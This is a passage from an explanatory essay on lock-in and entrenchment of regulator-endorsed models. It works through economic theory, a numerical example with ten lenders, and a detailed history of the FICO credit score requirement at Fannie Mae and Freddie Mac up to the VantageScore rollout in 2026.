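# How regulator-endorsed models become entrenched and what that means for certified AI

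## What regulatory endorsement is and why a model can become hard to replace

An endorsed model is a model, formula, rating or test that a regulator requires, accepts by name or rewards with lighter treatment. Regulators endorse models because they want to compare decisions across firms and rarely have the staff to examine every firm's private method from scratch. This can become a problem when somebody builds a better model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy home loans from US lenders, for years required credit scores from old versions of the FICO model, even though FICO's maker had released newer ones. Lenders, insurers and investors had built their software and price tables around the old scores, so switching to a newer version meant changing those too.

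The incumbent is the endorsed model now in use, or the firm that sells it. Entrenchment is the continued use of an endorsed model after a better one is available. The term is neutral. An old model may stay in use because the drawbacks of replacing it outweigh the benefits.

### Forms of endorsement

The plainest form of endorsement is a rule that requires firms to use a named model. Under a safe harbour, which is less strict, firms may use any sound method, but a firm that uses the named one knows in advance that the regulator will accept the result, while a firm with another method has to argue its case. Regulators can also reward the choice they prefer, for instance by letting a bank hold less capital against a highly rated bond, or by asking for less paperwork. The law may also presume that whoever follows a recognised standard complies with the legal duty behind it, as the EU AI Act does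 for developers who follow its harmonised standards. An authority can still rebut the presumption, but it has to make the case that the developer did not meet the duty.

Only a direct requirement formally excludes other models. But firms compare the cost of using the named model with the cost of defending a different one, and a safe harbour or a presumption can push them towards the named model about as strongly as a requirement would.

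Most endorsements rest on validation, in which a regulator or its agent confirms that a model meets set requirements. Validation often ends in a certificate, a formal finding that a particular system or version meets those requirements. Because a certificate covers only one version, the maker of an improved version must go through validation again. Until the new version is certified, the worse one is the only lawful or convenient choice.

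### The approved system and the test

An endorsement can entrench an approved system, such as a particular scoring formula or medical device. It can also entrench the evaluation standard, the agreed test or method by which a regulator judges systems. A rival can displace an ageing system by passing the same test, but an ageing test continues to shape every system that has to pass it, including new ones. Systems get no credit for improvements that the test does not measure.

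An old test also gives developers time to learn how to game it, which means improving the measured result without improving what the measure stands for. For example, an engineer who tunes an engine to a fixed laboratory cycle can cut emissions in the laboratory without cutting them on the road. But buyers and regulators can compare results across makers and years only if every system took the same test, so each revision makes new results incomparable with earlier ones.

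Regulators commonly let systems approved under old rules stay in use when the rules change, a practice called grandfathering, so replacing a test does not by itself remove the systems that passed the old one. Regulators can instead set an expiry date, after which an approval lapses unless they renew it.

### Why users stay with an old model

In the 1980s, economists worked out how such persistence arises, mostly by studying products that no regulator had chosen. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people who choose in turn between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. In its numerical example, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it and B's by 3, so the two would be equal at thirty adoptions each, and at a hundred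 B would give 34 and A only 20. But the first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and B never reaches thirty adoptions. Chance events near the start can thus settle the outcome. Arthur concluded that the resulting path need not be efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies would not easily change it.

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without typebars did not need the layout. Typing teachers then developed touch typing on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most offices owned, which gave offices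 more reason to buy it. By David's account, the makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905 because changing a machine's keys cost less than retraining typists.

David described the process with an urn of coloured balls. Somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, which raises the chance of drawing that colour again. If this rule is strengthened so that returns increase without bound, one colour's share tends to 100% with probability one, though nobody can tell at the start which colour it will be.

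These accounts involve two forces that are easy to confuse. A switching cost is what a user must spend once to move to another model, on new software, retraining staff and a fresh set of historical data. A network effect is the gain each user gets from others using the same model. A new user faces no switching cost but may still choose the old model because everyone else uses it. Farrell and Klemperer's survey of both forces lists mistakes, splintering and waiting among the ways users fail to coordinate.

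Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked when this failure amounts to what they called excess inertia. In a 1985 paper on standardisation, they showed that identical firms with complete information would not stay stuck with an inferior standard, since each could count on the others to move, but that uncertainty about what the others want is enough to stop them. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers changes that have to happen gradually. Early movers bear most of the burden of incompatibility, so each user prefers to move late. The paper also identifies the opposite danger, excess momentum. As others leave, the remaining users have fewer people to be compatible with, and may follow them into a change that was not worth making.

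A third source of delay is institutional inertia, which comes from rules, procedures, staff habits and the need for many bodies to agree. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared an organisation's internal information channels and codes to long-lived capital equipment. If an agency has trained its examiners on one model, written its manuals around it and recorded twenty years of decisions in its terms, it would have to rebuild those channels and codes for a successor.

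### Ten lenders and two models

In a small numerical example of these forces, ten lenders all use an old model of quality 5, and a new model has quality 8. Each lender's payoff is the quality of its model plus 1 for every other lender using the same model, minus a one-time 2 if it switches.

If all ten lenders use the old model, each gets 5 + 9 = 14. If all ten use the new one, each gets 8 + 9 = 17, or 15 after the cost of moving. But a lender that moves alone gets 8 − 2 = 6. If *k* of the other nine have already moved, staying yields 14 − *k* and moving yields 6 + *k*, so moving is better only if at least five others have already moved.

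| Other lenders already on the new model | Staying | Moving, at a cost of 2 | Moving, at a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 9 | 5 | 15 | 13 |

With a switching cost of 2, this is lock-in, a form of entrenchment in which everyone would gain from changing together, even after paying for the change, but nobody would gain from changing alone. With a switching cost of 4, a complete move would leave each lender with 13 instead of 14, so staying is the right choice even though the new model is better. An outside observer would see ten lenders on an inferior model in both cases, and could tell the cases apart only by knowing the switching cost.

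The last column also shows Farrell and Saloner's excess momentum. If six lenders have moved for whatever reason, the seventh does better by following (10) than by staying (8), and so do the rest. All ten then end up with 13 each, which is worse than where they started.

### The objection that somebody would have fixed it

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long argued that cases like the first one hardly ever occur in markets. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the evidence on keyboards. David had relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the rival Dvorak layout supposedly repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) report that August Dvorak himself supervised the Navy study, that its design favoured his keyboard, and that several other studies found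 little or no advantage in it. On this evidence, QWERTY looks much more like the lender facing a cost of 4.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that a choice can persist without being a market failure. It may do no harm, or it may look wrong only in hindsight, because nobody could have known better at the time. A lasting choice is inefficient only if people failed to adopt a feasible alternative that they knew of or could have found, and that was worth its full cost. They argued that such missed opportunities should be rare because they are also chances to profit. Reading Arthur's figures as the returns to firms at two rival sites, they calculated that with a hundred eventual arrivals the landowner at the better site could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting firms, against 1,450 for the landowner at the other. The owner of a better technology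 can subsidise early users in the same way. Sony's Betamax video recorder had a lead of about two years in the United States, but VHS, which had a longer playing time, outsold it within months of arriving.

The ten lenders have remedies of this kind. Suppose the seller of the new model promises that if a lender moves and too few others follow, the seller will top up that lender's payoff to slightly more than 14. Moving is now safe, so all ten move, each gets 15, and the seller never pays out. Alternatively, five lenders could sign an agreement to move together. Each would get only 10 for a while, but the other five would then be getting 9 and could get 11 by following.

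Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether participants in experimental markets would stick with an inferior product and found no case of it, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

David's answer was partly about how to define lock-in. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) points out that if everyone would gain from a change after paying all its costs, including the cost of negotiating it, rational people would already have made it. A definition that requires such a gain therefore rules out lock-in almost by construction. David uses the term for any outcome, good or bad, that sustains itself until something from outside disturbs it. In his view, a bad outcome usually persists because of the cost of getting many people to act at once. The definition used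 for the ten lenders falls between the two positions because it counts each lender's switching cost but not the cost of reaching agreement. The lenders would jointly gain 10 points from moving, 1 each, so if lawyers and meetings would cost them 12, they are locked in under this definition even though moving would not be worthwhile.

Two of David's other points hold up better than his keyboard story. The first is that people seldom just put up with a bad arrangement. They patch it, and the money spent on patches looks like progress, although part of it is a delayed cost of an early choice. The second is that Liebowitz and Margolis borrowed their test from the economist Oliver Williamson but dropped half of it. Williamson distinguished remedies that private parties can arrange from remedies that need the state. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*,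 still blame David's article for fixing two misconceptions in many readers' minds. On free markets, though, the sceptics have the stronger evidence.

### What changes when a regulator accepts only one model

Keyboards and video recorders had no regulator. David considered whether political interference had fixed the keyboard layout but set the idea aside, since makers and buyers were free to choose. Liebowitz and Margolis also limited their claim to cases of free choice. Their remedies depend on voluntary deals, and they accepted that where deals are impossible or coerced, "suboptimal solutions might have considerable permanence". They did not think law always entrenches early choices, noting that when US states passed statutes for limited liability companies, the earliest version of a provision did not reliably become the common one. But state legislatures can choose which neighbour to copy,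 a freedom that a lender under a federal requirement does not have.

Suppose the regulator in the example accepts only results from the old model. A lender that moves alone no longer gets 6, because it can't use the new model's results for the purpose it needs them for. It has still spent 2, so its payoff is −2. The payoff is the same if five others have moved, or all nine, so there is no longer a tipping point at five. The seller's promise also fails, because no number of followers would now cover the cost of moving. A much better model wouldn't help either, since a lone mover's payoff would still be −2 at quality 80.

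The effect of a softer endorsement depends on the size of the privilege it confers. If every user of the old model receives regulatory relief worth 2 points, each of the ten lenders gets 16 points by staying and 15 if they all switch. They would now vote against the better model even if they could decide together. The relief has nothing to do with the model's quality, and the regulator could attach it to the new model at any time.

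One way out is parallel acceptance, a period in which the regulator accepts both the old and the new model. In the example, this restores the original payoffs, so a lender that moves alone still gets 6 instead of 14. Parallel acceptance works much better if the two models are made compatible. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters and the use of several systems side by side as one route, along with uncoordinated adoption, negotiation in a standards body and following a leader. If a reliable conversion table let users of either score deal with users of the other, each lender would get the full 9 points of network benefit on either model. A lender moving alone would then get 8 + 9 − 2 = 15 and would switch at once. At a switching cost of 4, it would get only 13 by switching, so it would stay, which is also best for the group.

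The regulator can also require all ten lenders to switch to the new model by a set date, a power that keyboard sellers never had. This solves the lenders' coordination problem, but it helps them only if switching is cheap enough. A mandate raises all ten to 15 if switching costs 2, and lowers all ten to 13 if it costs 4. The regulator therefore needs a sound estimate of the switching cost, and the firms with the best figures are those that would have to pay it.

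## How the FICO score became a requirement in US mortgage lending

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay on time. Fair Isaac Corporation, now usually called FICO, introduced the FICO score in 1989. It runs from 300 to 850. FICO writes the formula, and three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, run it on the records they collect from lenders. Because the bureaus' records differ, one person usually has three scores. The formula leaves out income and occupation, so a high score shows that someone has handled credit well but not that they can afford a particular house.

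Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, who can then lend the money again. The two companies bundle the mortgages into securities and guarantee payment to the investors who buy them. Both publish guides to the loans they will accept, and for decades those guides required a FICO score. A lender could still make a mortgage without one if it kept the loan or sold it elsewhere. The requirement began as a condition set by two very large buyers. It became a regulator's decision in 2008, when the new Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) took control of both companies during the financial crisis.

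### Freddie Mac's choice in 1995

In the early 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac controlled the quality of loans through thick rulebooks, which lenders interpreted differently. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) describes how one lender's "A-" loan could look much like another's "B". Brokers, who earned a commission on each loan, merged credit files from several bureaus into one report and could correct it by hand. The two companies kept adding rules to close the loopholes.

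Fair Isaac first hoped to sell a new mortgage score calculated from these merged reports, but the two companies would not buy loans scored on data that brokers could manipulate. Freddie Mac was meanwhile building its own statistical model, for which it had data on many past mortgages and their outcomes. For the credit part of that model, it used the general-purpose score that the bureaus already sold for credit cards and small loans, though nobody told Fair Isaac exactly why. Poon points out that Freddie Mac could have kept brokers away from the data just as well by buying the bureaus' raw records electronically and weighing them in its own model. Freddie Mac at first also accepted a rival score, but it predicted only bankruptcy, not every bureau sold it, and it seems to have dropped out of use.

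Freddie Mac announced its choice in a letter to the industry dated July 11, 1995, which set the line for a prime loan at a score of about 660. In its own data, borrowers with scores under 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than those above 660. Freddie Mac meant the line to be flexible, so a large down payment or a high income could make up for a lower score. Fannie Mae had adopted the same line by October. A former Fair Isaac specialist told Poon that Fannie Mae had little choice, because loans that failed Freddie Mac's new screen were passing under Fannie Mae's older rules. If so, Fannie Mae had a reason to follow even if it saw no value in a common standard.

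The rating agency Standard & Poor's spread the FICO score to the rest of the market. It offered to validate lenders' underwriting software and used the score as one of its benchmarks, which pushed software makers to include it. In 1998, only half of prime mortgages and 30% of non-prime ones had a credit score in their data files, but by 2003 nearly all did.

These figures are relevant to a dispute over who made the score a standard. FICO (2018) told FHFA that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae adopted its score because lenders were already using it widely, inside and outside the mortgage market. Poon's account supports this for cards and small loans, but the score became nearly universal in mortgage lending only after the two companies had endorsed it.

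Lenders later had to use Classic FICO, a set of three formulas: FICO Score 5 at Equifax, FICO Score 4 at TransUnion and FICO Score 2 at Experian. By the end of 2017, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had used this set for more than 12 years, so they had probably updated the requirement at least once since 1995. Neither company adopted newer versions such as FICO 8 and FICO 9.

### One score's path through the system

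FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) lists the users of the score in more detail than any other public document of the time. Suppose an applicant wants to borrow 90% of a house's price. A reseller buys a report and a score from each bureau and merges them into one file, the tri-merge report. The lender follows Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's rules to pick one representative score, say 670. It checks this score against the minimum for the type of loan, and often against a stricter minimum of its own.

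The lender then enters the application into one of the two companies' automated underwriting systems. Freddie Mac's system weighs the score together with the down payment, debts, income and assets. Fannie Mae's system checks that the score meets the minimum and then assesses the risk from the credit report itself.

If the system approves the loan, a published grid converts the score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value into an upfront fee. Because the applicant is borrowing more than 80% of the price, the loan also needs extra protection against default, usually mortgage insurance, and the insurer bases its premium partly on the score. Once Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac buys the loan, it discloses the score to investors. They use it in prepayment models, which estimate how soon borrowers will pay off their loans and so stop paying interest. Other investors take on part of the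 default risk for a fee, and they also use the score to price that risk.

A new score would have meant work at every step.

| Step | Who would have to rebuild what | Main kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Credit report | Resellers: the software that merges the bureaus' files and sends them on | Switching cost |
| Loan eligibility | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: minimum scores. Lenders: credit policies and their own underwriting systems | Switching cost, plus institutional inertia at banks, whose supervisors expect formal checks of any new model |
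| Automated underwriting | Freddie Mac: an input to its risk model. Fannie Mae: its minimum-score check | Switching cost |
| Price grids | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: the fee tables. Lenders: the pricing that depends on them | Switching cost |
| Mortgage insurance | Insurers: pricing models and premium schedules, which they must then file with each state's regulator | Switching cost for the models, institutional inertia for the filings |
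| Investor disclosure and prepayment models | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: disclosure systems. Investors: models fitted to years of old scores | Switching cost, plus a network effect |

Most of these are switching costs. The network effect is mostly among investors. In the main market for these securities, buyers agree on a price before they know which loans they will get, which works because they regard the securities as similar. Firms that FHFA consulted asked whether some loan pools would end up with one score and others with another, which might make the securities harder to trade. Lenders faced a smaller version of the same problem, since a lender that also made loans for other buyers would have to run two processes if those buyers kept the old score.

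Some of the delay came from institutional inertia and had little to do with credit scores. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not start converting until they had finished a separate project to issue a common security, due in 2019.

The cost of switching also depended on which score replaced Classic FICO. FICO designs each new version so that a given score represents the same risk as before, so a 620 under FICO 9 should mean the same as a 620 under Classic FICO. VantageScore, which the three credit bureaus launched in 2006 as a rival, uses the same 300 to 850 range, but its 620 represents a different risk. FHFA noted that users can't convert one score into the other by adding a fixed number of points, because the two formulas rank borrowers somewhat differently. Investors could therefore reuse their old models fairly well with a newer FICO score, but much less well with a rival's score.

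This compatibility protected FICO's business, but it was not enough to get lenders to adopt newer versions of its score. FICO had less reason to mind than a rival would, because it earned a royalty whichever version lenders used.

### What the regulator found in 2017

FHFA had each company compare Classic FICO with FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0. The companies measured how accurately each score predicted default on loans they had bought and how many applicants each could score. They also ran their underwriting systems with the newer scores to see whether more loans would qualify. FHFA concluded that requiring a different score would bring "only marginal benefits."

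It still thought an update was desirable. The newer formulas were slightly more accurate and reflected economic changes since the financial crisis. They ignored debts that a collection agency had already recovered, gave less weight to medical debts, and could count rent payments in the rare cases where landlords had reported them. VantageScore could also score people with very short or inactive credit histories, such as someone whose only account was a three-month-old credit card. FICO objected that such limited histories could not support a reliable score, and that most of these people would score too low for a mortgage or no longer wanted credit.

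Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac expected to need 12 to 18 months to convert to a new credit score, and the rest of the industry at least 12 to 24. Firms wanted both companies to move together, and most thought adopting one new score would be quicker than adopting two. With two scores in use, insurers would need two premium schedules, and lenders could submit whichever score earned a borrower the better price. FHFA planned to decide in 2018, but Congress passed a law that year changing the procedure.

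The benefit looked small partly because the score no longer added much to predictions of default. FHFA reported that both companies' underwriting systems predicted default more precisely than any of the three scores alone, whichever score a lender supplied. A score summarizes a borrower's credit history, whereas the underwriting systems also use income, assets and down payment. Two applicants can both score 670 even if one has a year's income in savings and the other has none.

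Fannie Mae had gone further and removed the score from its risk calculation. Poon dates this to about 2000, when the secrecy of FICO's formula became a political issue. Fannie Mae's software instead used the credit bureaus' detailed records, a method Freddie Mac could have chosen in 1995. Lenders still had to supply a FICO score whenever the borrower had one, because investors needed it to compare Fannie Mae's securities with others. At Fannie Mae, the score remained mainly in the eligibility minimums, price grids and disclosures, where it mattered more that everyone else used the score than that it was accurate.

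Given these findings, it was reasonable to keep Classic FICO in 2017. A slight gain in accuracy, most of which the underwriting systems already captured, would hardly have justified converting the whole industry. Classic FICO was entrenched, since better scores existed, but nobody had shown that the industry was locked in. FHFA asked whether relying on a single provider had created a monopoly. It warned that the bureaus might favour the score they owned and that competing scores might become too lenient in order to win lenders, but it did not discuss what would happen if FICO raised its price.

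### The price of a required score

FICO earns a royalty each time a bureau produces one of its scores. In a letter to FICO's chief executive, US senator Josh Hawley (2026) said the mortgage royalty had risen from $0.60 to $10.00 within five years. Equifax, a co-owner of VantageScore, gives the same figures in nearly the same words, including an estimate that the latest doubling could cost the industry about $500 million, so the two statements are probably not independent. The $0.60 starting price is also a simplification. According to American Banker's *FICO's new pricing program met with cautious optimism*, FICO sold mortgage scores in price tiers until 2024, when it charged $3.50. The price was $4.95 in 2025. In 2026 it was either $10 or $4.95 plus another $33 if the loan closed.

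Each application needs three scores, so at these prices the royalties for one applicant rose from $1.80 to $30. Borrowers often have more than one credit check before they buy, and under the per-score price FICO collects its royalty even if the loan never closes.

Hawley cites an operating margin of about 88% for FICO's Scores business in fiscal 2025. The margin was already 88% before the steepest price increases, according to the earlier accounts shown in *Segment Information*, which match fiscal 2023. It is high mostly because running an existing formula once more costs so little. The figure covers card and car-loan scores as well as mortgage scores, and it leaves out share-based pay and some head-office costs.

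FICO's quarterly report (2026) shows that Scores revenue rose 45% to $1,238 million in the nine months to June 2026, while the segment's costs rose 17%. *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that revenue from mortgage originations rose 72% in the following quarter, although volumes fell by a high single-digit percentage. If volumes fell by 8%, FICO earned about 87% more per score than a year earlier.

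FICO defended its 2025 price of $4.95 a score by saying that its royalties came to about 0.2% of average closing costs of $6,000, less than any other item on the bill. It said the royalties made up about 15% of a tri-merge report costing $80 to $100 or more, and the bureaus and resellers kept the rest. It also said the old price bore no relation to the score's value, because contracts with the bureaus had stopped it from raising the royalty for decades.

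The arithmetic is roughly right, and even at $10 each, the three royalties would be only 0.5% of the same closing costs. The royalties are too small to keep people from buying homes, but that does not refute the charge of monopoly pricing, as Hawley noted. Their small share of the bill makes an increase easier to impose, because nobody abandons a house purchase over $30 and a lender that refused to pay would lose access to its two largest loan buyers.

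FICO's complaint about markups is stronger. In October 2025, FICO offered resellers a licence to calculate scores themselves and so avoid the bureaus' markup (FICO, 2025). Equifax (2025) said the announcement and the doubled price showed FICO's "monopoly pricing power". But the bureaus also gained from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's rules. For a card or car loan, a lender usually buys from one bureau and can make the three compete. A mortgage lender had to buy from all three, and FHFA found in 2017 that a tri-merge report could cost more than three times as much as a single one.

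### Requirement or quality

The requirement probably explains most of FICO's power to raise the price of its scores for mortgages, but it doesn't explain why the score is popular elsewhere or why the increases came when they did.

Better quality can't explain the sixteenfold price rise, because the required product stayed the same. Lenders paid $10 in 2026 for versions that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had been using since about 2005, and the 2017 tests had already found newer scores slightly more accurate. The price of the rival VantageScore 4.0 suggests that the formula itself is cheap to supply. Experian offered it at $0.99 per mortgage score. TransUnion did the same, and gave it away to lenders that bought a FICO score, according to HousingWire. But the bureaus are trying to win a market and can subsidise the score from the sale of credit reports, so these prices may understate what a score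 would cost under lasting competition.

FICO's best evidence that its score is good is that many lenders use it when they don't have to. In 2018, FICO cited a study that found that lenders used its scores in over 90% of US consumer lending decisions. It also says that most lenders and investors outside the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac market choose its score for mortgages. This shows that the score is useful and that FICO would probably be a large supplier without any endorsement. But lenders who might later want to sell a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had good reason to collect the required score, so their choice was only partly voluntary.

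By FICO's own count, mortgage originations account for about 1% of the scores used in credit decisions. Ehsan reports that mortgages brought in 58% of Scores revenue in the quarter to September 2026. These figures come from different years and count different things, but FICO evidently earns many times more from a mortgage score than from a credit card score, which it sells in an unregulated market. A decision about a house is worth more than a decision about a credit card, as FICO would argue, but a seller can charge according to the buyer's gain only if the buyer has no good alternative.

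FICO describes much of that value as the benefit of a common measure that lenders, insurers and investors all understand. This is a real network effect, but another reasonably accurate score could provide the same benefit if everyone used it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac allowed FICO to charge for that benefit by choosing its score for the whole market.

In its 2018 letter, FICO argued that it had always faced competition, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no obligation to it and could replace its score at any time. But the two companies had little direct reason to resist a price increase, since lenders and borrowers paid for the score and had no say in choosing it. Replacing the score would also have taken a year or more after a decision, long enough for FICO to profit from higher prices in the meantime.

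The timing of the steep price increases is harder to attribute to the requirement, which had been in force for about 25 years before they began. If FICO is right that its earlier contracts with the bureaus held the royalty down, the requirement gave FICO the opportunity to charge more and the new contracts let it do so. A regulator looking at the price in 2017 would have seen little sign of a problem.

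FICO's shares fell 26.5% on September 29, 2026, the day after FHFA said that VantageScore would share a single pricing table with FICO at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The announcement did not change the accuracy of either score, so the fall gives a rough estimate of what investors thought the endorsement was worth. It does not isolate the effect of VantageScore's lower price, since investors may also have expected lenders to pick whichever score was more generous to a borrower. Ehsan reports that FICO's chief executive, Will Lansing, said in November that the company had not yet lost significant volume to VantageScore, which charged about a tenth of FICO's price.

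## Replacing the FICO score, 2018 to 2028

In 2018, the Credit Score Competition Act, section 310 of a larger banking law, interrupted FHFA's choice of a new score. It required the agency to set up a formal process for validating new scores. FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) gives the dates of what followed. The agency dropped its own decision in July 2018 and began writing a rule, which it published in August 2019. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac invited applications in February 2020. They validated Classic FICO in November 2020 and took almost two more years to assess the new scores.

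On October 24, 2022, FHFA approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Both use trended data, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time, and both count rent payments when the credit file contains them. The new procedure gave FICO's rival a defined route to approval, but it had taken more than four years, about 13 months of it for the rule and most of the rest for applications and testing.

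### A plan that needed both scores

Under the 2022 plan, lenders would have to deliver both new scores with every loan. They could also buy reports from two credit bureaus instead of three, an option known as bi-merge. The industry then had to convert its systems, and FHFA spent 2023 consulting it on how to do so. Nearly a thousand firms and individuals answered a survey, and many wanted data on how the new scores would have performed on past loans.

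Under a timetable from October 2023, lenders could start using two credit reports in early 2024, and both new scores would become compulsory and replace Classic FICO in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Inman's *Rollout of new mortgage credit scoring models pushed back* (2025). In February 2024, FHFA delayed the two-report option to the end of 2025. HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast* attributes that delay to concerns among industry groups and members of Congress. On January 16, 2025, FHFA postponed the whole plan without setting a new date.

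FHFA attributed the postponement to industry feedback, but a more concrete obstacle was the missing data on FICO 10T. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026) says the schedule for both scores depended partly on obtaining and publishing historical scores. The two companies published VantageScore 4.0 data in July 2024 but did not agree terms with FICO for the 10T data until December 2025. National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* (2025) said that agreement removed the final obstacle.

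The plan gave FICO some control over when its own product would be replaced. Because the plan required both scores, it could not start until FICO 10T was ready. Lenders still had to buy Classic FICO in the meantime, so FICO had little to lose by waiting. This does not prove that FICO held out on purpose, since either side can hold up a contract.

### How lender choice got the change moving

On July 8, 2025, FHFA announced that lenders could use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0. Under this parallel acceptance, the adoption of VantageScore no longer had to wait for FICO 10T.

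Using only one score per loan also reduced the technical work. In 2023, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had published a new data format that could have carried several scores for each loan. Now they could keep the old format and add a code to mark the VantageScore loans. They also kept the three-bureau report so that lenders would have less to change.

The historical scores addressed a different obstacle, the need for investors to refit their models. One file in Fannie Mae's *Historical Credit Score Files* covers 29.8 million loans. An investor can match each loan to its published repayment record and refit a prepayment or default model to the new score. The data start in 2013 because the bureaus have no consistent trended data from before then.

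The VantageScore data had been public for six months when FHFA postponed the plan in January 2025, so releasing the data was not enough to bring about the change. Dropping the requirement for both scores probably mattered at least as much.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then announced a limited rollout of the new arrangement on April 22, 2026, initially for 21 lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*. They wanted lenders of different sizes and types so they could check every step from underwriting to delivery before opening the system to everyone. On September 4, FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, ordered them to accept VantageScore 4.0 from all lenders, ending what had become a 50-lender limit. They began doing so on September 9.

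During the limited rollout, each score had its own table of upfront fees. The two companies changed the fees last, aligning them across both scores on September 30 so that lenders no longer had to work with two sets of prices. This removed an obstacle to using VantageScore, but the market had already opened by then, so the change can't explain why it opened.

FICO 10T is due to take 26 months to get from published data to general use, exactly as long as VantageScore 4.0 took. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) describes FHFA's timetable of November 24, 2026. The data was published in July 2026, and the timetable sets pilot loans for December 2027, a limited rollout for April 2028 and broad use for September 2028. In the meantime, lenders are to study the data, and the underwriting systems, price tables and rules for mortgage insurers all need updating.

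The schedule looks cautious because the industry has just made similar changes for VantageScore. Some trade groups want the schedule shortened. The Federal Housing Administration, the government mortgage insurer, plans to accept both new scores from January 1, 2027.

Classic FICO still has no firm retirement date. FHFA said in early October 2026 that it had not announced one. Baynes (2026), in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, reports that under the November timetable the old score will retire when FICO 10T becomes broadly available in September 2028. But FHFA calls all the later dates targets that may change. Even if FHFA meets them, lenders will have waited almost six years since the new scores were approved, and 14 years since 2014, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac say they began working to replace the old one.

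### Uptake and lenders' doubts

*FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Once, 2026) reports that lenders used VantageScore 4.0 for more than 9% of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac turned into securities between May 1 and August 31, 2026, a large share for a programme limited to 50 lenders. In September, 37% of applications for conventional loans (those without government insurance) in Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system, included a VantageScore 4.0 score.

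The 9% refers to completed loans, and the 37% to applications that included the score, whether or not the lender relied on it. Lenders can obtain both scores through the underwriting systems, so some of those applications probably included a FICO score too. That may explain why FICO's chief executive could say in November that the company had not yet lost significant volume.

Other lenders are holding back. *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) presents this as the majority view, which is hard to reconcile with the 37%. Melissa Cohn, a regional vice president at William Raveis Mortgage in New York, said her company would keep using FICO until forced to change. She regards Classic FICO as more conservative and sees a risk in VantageScore's scoring of people with only one month of credit history. She also worries about the expense if loan buyers prefer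 different scores.

Investors also had doubts. *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock, 2026) reported that in June, firms that deal in mortgage securities were still working out how the new scores compared with Classic FICO, or setting temporary rating policies until they had more data.

Cohn's position is sensible as long as the old score remains acceptable. It also suggests that accepting both scores can start the switch without completing it. If enough lenders agree with her, Classic FICO will stay in use until FHFA sets a deadline and keeps to it.

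### Why picking the higher score costs the buyer of the loan

A lender may prefer VantageScore because it can qualify a borrower for a lower fee, whether or not it is more accurate. Desmond Smith of United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a FICO score of, say, 642 and a VantageScore of 708, where the higher score puts them in a cheaper row of the fee table. If the fee falls by half a percentage point on a $300,000 loan, the borrower saves $1,500, and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac collects that much less for guaranteeing the same loan.

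But Ali Ault, a loan originator, said that people with long credit histories, including her, tend to score lower on VantageScore 4.0 than on Classic FICO. A lender can therefore gain by checking both scores and delivering the higher one, much as a bond issuer can shop for a rating.

Under the 2022 plan, the buyer would have seen both scores on every loan, but with lender choice it sees only the one the lender picked. Soon after FHFA announced the policy, Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025) of the actuarial consulting firm Milliman warned about the effect in *"Lender choice" introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*.

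The problem arises even if both scores are equally accurate. Suppose Fannie Mae buys 200 loans. Half the borrowers are sound, with an expected loss of $1,000 each, and half are weak, with an expected loss of $3,000 each. Each score rates a borrower either high or low and is right 80% of the time, and the two scores make their mistakes independently.

If every lender uses the same score, 100 borrowers get a high rating, of whom 80 are sound and 20 are weak. Their average expected loss is $1,400. The other 100 get a low rating and have an average expected loss of $2,600. Fannie Mae charges these amounts as fees and collects $400,000, which equals its total expected losses.

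Now suppose that lenders check both scores and deliver the higher one.

| The borrower's two scores | Loans | Average expected loss | Fee the lender pays |
|---|---|---|---|
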